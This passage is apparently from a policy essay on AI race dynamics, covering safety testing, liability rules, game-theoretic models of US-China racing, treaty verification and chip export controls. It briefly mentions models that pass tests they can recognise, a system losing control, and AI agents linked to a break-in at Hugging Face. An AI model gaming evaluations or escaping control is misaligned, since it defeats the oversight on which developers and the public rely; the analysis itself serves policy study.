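A weak test could be worse than none if people trust it too much. In the earlier example, 10% of untested models were dangerous, and a model that passed a test it could recognise still had about a 6% chance of being dangerous. If customers respond to a pass by giving the model more access to their systems, and the expected damage rises in proportion, then giving it more than about 1.6 times as much access would put them in greater danger than they were without the test. After the better test, which left a 2% chance, the threshold would be about 4.6 times as much access.

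Karpf expects embedded evaluators in particular to give false assurance, and compares them with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and Karpf predicts that an evaluator who works in the same office, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. Karpf thinks supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. This is a serious objection to voluntary evaluation, but it supports mandatory evaluation with public enforcement.

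Companies that would have spent more on safety may also cut back to the legal minimum if courts treat compliance as enough. This risk is greater if the minimum is low. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calls Anthropic's draft bill, with its $1 billion damage threshold, "a bad joke" and self-serving.

Continued liability and standards that an agency can update, both discussed earlier, would limit this effect. A national law that left states free to require more would also limit it, an approach that *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) calls "a federal floor, not a ceiling".

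### Fewer developers, more power

In Gan's model, the race would become safer if the cost of testing drove a developer out of the market, as critics warn it could, because the probability of catastrophe is 75% with three developers and 53% with two. The formula also implies that a single developer would choose the same pace as under the common rule, with a risk of about 6%, because it would have no rivals to beat and would bear all of the industry's hazard itself.

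But the model covers only catastrophe. It leaves out what a company with no rivals could charge, whom it could refuse to serve, and how much influence it would have over a government that depended on it. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports a warning from Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor, that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could create an oligopoly with power over public policy. His warning is harder to dismiss because he could profit from Anthropic's dominance. In *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), Clément Delangue takes a similar view and thinks the industry needs competition rather than consolidation.

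Going by Gan's own figures, this trade-off seems partly avoidable. Three developers under a common rule run a risk of about 6%, compared with 53% for two that race, so binding all the developers is much safer than losing one of them. But a common rule gives power to whoever enforces it, and a government that could halt any company's models might use that power against its critics. Limits like those in Anthropic's proposal reduce that danger but slow the response to an emergency.

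### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts. Companies covered by California's law could disclose what compliance costs them, and researchers could study whether customers grow careless after a model passes a test. The size of the risk is harder to establish. Doctorow's blog Pluralistic (2026) likens the case for precautions to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence justifies belief because the possible reward is infinite. He thinks more data and computing power will no more produce a superintelligence than a horse will give birth to a locomotive.

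*Doctorow’s Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a review of Doctorow's 2026 book, replies that an AI need not be conscious to be dangerous. It also cites the blogger Ozy Brennan, who doubts the highest estimates of the risk but notes that governments routinely plan for 1% chances. A 1% risk is twice the 0.5% at which, as shown above, delay becomes worthwhile even under very generous assumptions about medicine. The comparison with Pascal therefore fails at 1%, though it would be fair if the risk were one in a billion.

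Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. A patient with a fatal illness may accept a 1% risk of catastrophe for a faster cure, while a healthy parent may refuse it, without either being wrong about the evidence. People also disagree about who may take such a risk on everyone's behalf. Merchant would not trust the companies with that decision, and Byrne fears a state that controls what people may publish.

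## Can rules hold if other countries keep racing?

A country that slows its own developers may fall behind one that does not. If each government expects the other to keep racing, each has a reason to delay rules of its own, and neither acts, even if both would prefer that everyone took more care. Competing companies face the same dilemma, but their government can fine any that move too hastily, while nobody can fine a superpower.

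Some people who want stricter rules share this worry. Amodei, who favours legislation to slow AI development, calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

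### Rules for selling and rules for building

A rule about what companies may sell in a market can bind foreign companies too. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to any developer that puts a covered model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. If a required test takes a month, American and Chinese models both reach European customers a month later, so the delay gives neither an advantage there.

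Such a rule still has gaps. During that month, a Chinese developer could sell the untested model in Brazil or Indonesia, or use it to help build the next one. It could also publish the weights, which Europeans could download regardless of the law. But a company that wants large European customers has to comply, and access to that market is usually worth far more than a month's sales elsewhere.

A government can enforce rules about how companies build AI only on companies it can inspect and punish. A Chinese laboratory with no business in California could ignore a California cap on computing power for research, or a required waiting period before a new model is allowed to help design its successor. The objection that foreign rivals will keep racing is therefore much stronger against limits on speed than against tests before sale.

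### What a lead can buy

A country that is ahead can slow down by as much as its lead before a rival catches up. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public release. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. Neither comparison covers unreleased models, so the true gap may be larger or smaller.

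Gan's model of three racing developers gives a rough estimate of how much a few months of delay would reduce the risk. In the case where full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, each month of shared delay lowers that probability by about two percentage points. If the leading American companies used a three-month lead to delay together, the probability would fall to about 69%. The best rule that delays them by no more than a year lowers it to 47%, but a year is longer than either estimate of the lead. These figures also leave out any danger from the Chinese developers, who would still be going at full speed.

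If rules delay American companies by a month, their lead over Chinese companies may shrink by less than a month. Chinese companies learn from American research and, through distillation, from American models, so they have less to copy when American progress slows. This effect weakens as Chinese companies catch up, and disappears once they can advance the frontier themselves.

### When pausing is in a country's own interest

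Roussel and colleagues ask when two self-interested states would stop racing towards superintelligence. In their model, each state chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution and can still win, with no risk of catastrophe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. The outcome depends on four variables:

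- **The capability gap** determines how likely the leader is to win if both states make the same choice.
- **The winner's advantage**, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*.
- **The cost of losing control**, *C*, falls on both states, whoever caused the disaster. If *C* is 3 and the winner takes all, catastrophe is three times as far below a safe defeat as victory is above it.
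- **Technological uncertainty**, σ, determines how much racing helps. At σ = 0.1, a state that races against an equal that pauses wins 82% of the time, close to the 80% in the two-developer game. At σ = 0.2, it wins 68% of the time.

Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state does better by pausing alongside a rival that pauses if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1

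and it does better by pausing even while its rival races if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1.

For equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first threshold is 1.6 and the second is 8.9. Below 1.6, both race. Above 8.9, both pause without having to trust each other. In between, each pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise, as in the stag hunt. The table gives the values of *C* for each result at three sizes of lead.

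| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

A leader that is very likely to win anyway has room to be careful, but the laggard may then see racing as its only chance to win. Roussel and colleagues call this case "Subversion". When the two states are close, they will pause without trusting each other only if they greatly fear catastrophe. Trust therefore matters in the widest range of cases when they are level, so diplomacy is most useful when neither side has much of a lead.

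Smaller stakes and more uncertainty both make restraint easier. For two equal states, reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ to 0.2 instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

The model probably makes a pause look too attractive, since it assumes that pausing removes all risk. It also has only two players, who cannot change their minds. The *C* that matters is the one political leaders believe in. Roussel and colleagues think it is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes governments have founded since 2023. Much of this evidence is American and predates the current administration. For example, they count President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as a sign of rising concern, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according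 to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Three ways to lose

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country can lose a race in three ways. Its rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, or both countries may lose control of the AI they build. Going faster addresses only the first danger and worsens the other two.

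An AI race between the United States and China could lead to war in several ways. Armed forces that fear falling behind automate more of their decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, which leaves people less time to think in a crisis. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count aircraft or missiles, so each may overestimate its chances of winning. If one country seems about to gain a decisive advantage, the other may attack its data centres to stop it. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, over which the two countries already risk a conflict.

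Rendall and colleagues also give reasons why a preventive war might not happen. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an attack by either on the other would be a desperate gamble. Some analysts expect nuclear deterrents to survive even against superintelligence. Political leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but the risk of losing control easier to ignore.

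They are pessimistic about a treaty too. States may refuse the monitoring it would need, and better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. An agreement between two countries would also leave out many others. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence.

They are more hopeful about China, which they think is not clearly racing. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people and organisations linked to the United States created almost all of the narrative of a Chinese race for superintelligence. That may be right about the government, but some Chinese companies do aim to build superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan for it with more than $53 billion of investment.

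Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if every other kind of cooperation fails. It needs no inspections, and it would raise the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it. Competing countries might still offset part of the added safety by moving faster, as competing developers do in Gan's model.

### What governments have agreed

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that warned of catastrophic risks from frontier AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and a smaller group of governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes. The Paris summit in February 2025 gave more attention to economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its final statement. None of these declarations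 limits what AI a country may build or lets anyone inspect what it builds.

The network of institutes began work in November 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In their first joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered AI agents. This joint testing is useful preparation for a treaty, because a limit based on test scores would fail if testers in different countries couldn't reproduce each other's scores.

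After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either government could use the channel to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not explain who will staff the channel, which incidents count, or what a government should do after an alert.

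American and Chinese security experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). A prompt call over the channel explaining that a company had lost control of its model might prevent retaliation. But the government responsible for making that call might not learn what had happened in time. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, and California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident.

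Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Before the meeting, he had also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither step limits how fast either country develops AI.

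### What China says it wants

In Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for human control in October 2023, along with testing based on a system's level of risk. It also opposes exclusive blocs and unilateral measures that keep other countries from obtaining AI technology, which is in effect a complaint about American chip controls.

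China also wants more influence over international rules. In 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, to be based in Shanghai. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

Chinese officials have publicly committed to cooperating on safety, but the 2023 initiative does not propose limits on capability or foreign inspections. An American proposal for a verified slowdown would test how far the commitment goes. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged the United States to bring up the pace of development in the September talks, arguing that it would be more foolish to ignore the opportunity than to test it.

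Each side attributes the talks to its own strength. Bessent doubted that there would be talks if China were ahead (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

### What a stronger agreement would need

An agreement to slow down would need a threshold, inspections and a response to cheating. Rendall and colleagues cite proposals for international restrictions on superintelligence or a worldwide moratorium on frontier development, including the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026).

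The measures the same group suggested for the United States differ in how easily a foreign inspector could check them. The temporary pause would be the easiest to check, because any training at all would violate it. A cap on capability research would be harder, and a limit on risk harder still, since American and Chinese assessors would have to agree on their risk estimates. A simple rule may therefore work better between rival countries than a more nuanced one that would do more good domestically.

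The US and Chinese governments would first need to agree on which models to limit. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the September talks to start with basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The simplest definition sets a threshold for the amount of computing used in a training run. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier cost estimate, a run of 10²⁶ calculations takes 100,000 chips about a month.

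At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, those chips would draw 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or anyone monitoring the electricity grid. But if better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then in a little over four years developers could match that model using 10²⁴ calculations. A hundred chips in an ordinary office building could perform those calculations in under ten months. A treaty based on computing power would therefore only delay developers, and its threshold would have to keep falling.

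Inspectors could compare the number of chips shipped from factories with the number in declared data centres, then visit those data centres to see what the chips were being used for. The chip count matters most for catching a secret site, since visits to declared data centres would not reveal one. If the limit on research were strict, chip records would have to be very accurate, because even a tiny secret diversion gave a cheater a large lead in Gan's model.

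The embedded evaluators that Amodei favours could detect things that a chip count would miss, such as a more efficient training method. But neither government is likely to let the other's citizens read its leading developers' code, and the role could be used for spying. Staff from a third country, or instruments that record only how much training takes place, would expose less but could miss more. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends starting this technical work before it is needed. It wants Washington to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity for them.

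The more a government fears a catastrophe, the less reliable inspections need to be. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with equal states, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a government that sets *C* at 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival is pausing too. If it sets *C* at 4, it needs to be only 31% sure. Better evidence about the danger can therefore partly make up for weaker inspections.

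Inspectors have to catch a violation before the cheater gains a lead that others cannot close. If gaining that lead takes ten months, and each monthly inspection has an independent 20% chance of finding the violation, inspectors will find it in time in about 89% of cases. The other country then needs an effective response. It could resume its own development, but this threat is credible only if it has kept its staff and data centres ready. It could also cut off chip supplies, or attack the secret site, though an attack would risk the war that the agreement was meant to prevent.

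### What inspectors achieved with missiles

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side told the other how many it had and where they were. Inspectors checked the declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed and returned at short notice to look for new ones. Each country also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. Despite decades of mutual suspicion, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991.

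The right to inspect ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Inspections had let two enemies disarm on a large scale without trusting each other, but they could not settle this dispute because they had ended before it arose.

A hotline can also become a way to carry out a treaty. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which then carried the notifications that the missile treaty required. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) discusses the centers as a model for the AI channel, provided that governments avoid the centers' limitations. One difference is that the missile treaty specified what each side had to report.

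Compliance with an AI agreement would be harder to verify than compliance with a missile treaty. Missiles are large and have no civilian use, and destroying them removes the threat. The chips that train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's software, and a thief can copy a finished model in minutes. Chip factories are the nearest equivalent of missile factories, because few companies can make the most advanced chips.

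### Export controls and a longer lead

Some people would rather prevent China from catching up than rely on its promises. In Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, democracies have a commanding lead if they tighten controls on advanced chips and disrupt distillation, and China is close to the frontier if they fail to do so. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Feith (2026) also defended export controls before the Senate, as a way to preserve America's economic and military advantages. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these controls because they hold back Chinese companies it competes with.

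Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has confirmed that the controls hurt. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes him as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In November 2026, the United States tightened its restrictions again, including on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is still the second-tier H200.

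The safety argument for this policy is that a longer lead gives the United States more time to be careful. If controls stretched the lead to a year, American developers could delay by up to a year to follow Gan's rule without falling behind. In a 2024 passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argued that a leader could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right.

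Rendall and colleagues reply that nothing makes the leader do so. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, and doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States built it. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo criticises the controls and the belief behind them that the first country to reach AGI wins.

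Smugglers also evade export controls. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs warns that they set up new front companies faster than regulators can respond, though it recommends better enforcement, not fewer controls. China is also building its own chips. Bessent said this was why China had ordered few H200s, though he thought its chips were probably many years behind. If China closes that gap, the United States will lose its advantage. It will also lose a way of counting China's chips, because foreign inspectors can trace imported chips more easily than domestic ones.

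The dispute over chips could also obstruct an agreement on safety. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that it was still unresolved after the Shenzhen summit. But Washington could offer to relax some chip controls in return for inspections. Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. Either way, American companies would still be racing one another, so a longer lead over China would make a domestic speed limit easier to accept but would not replace it.
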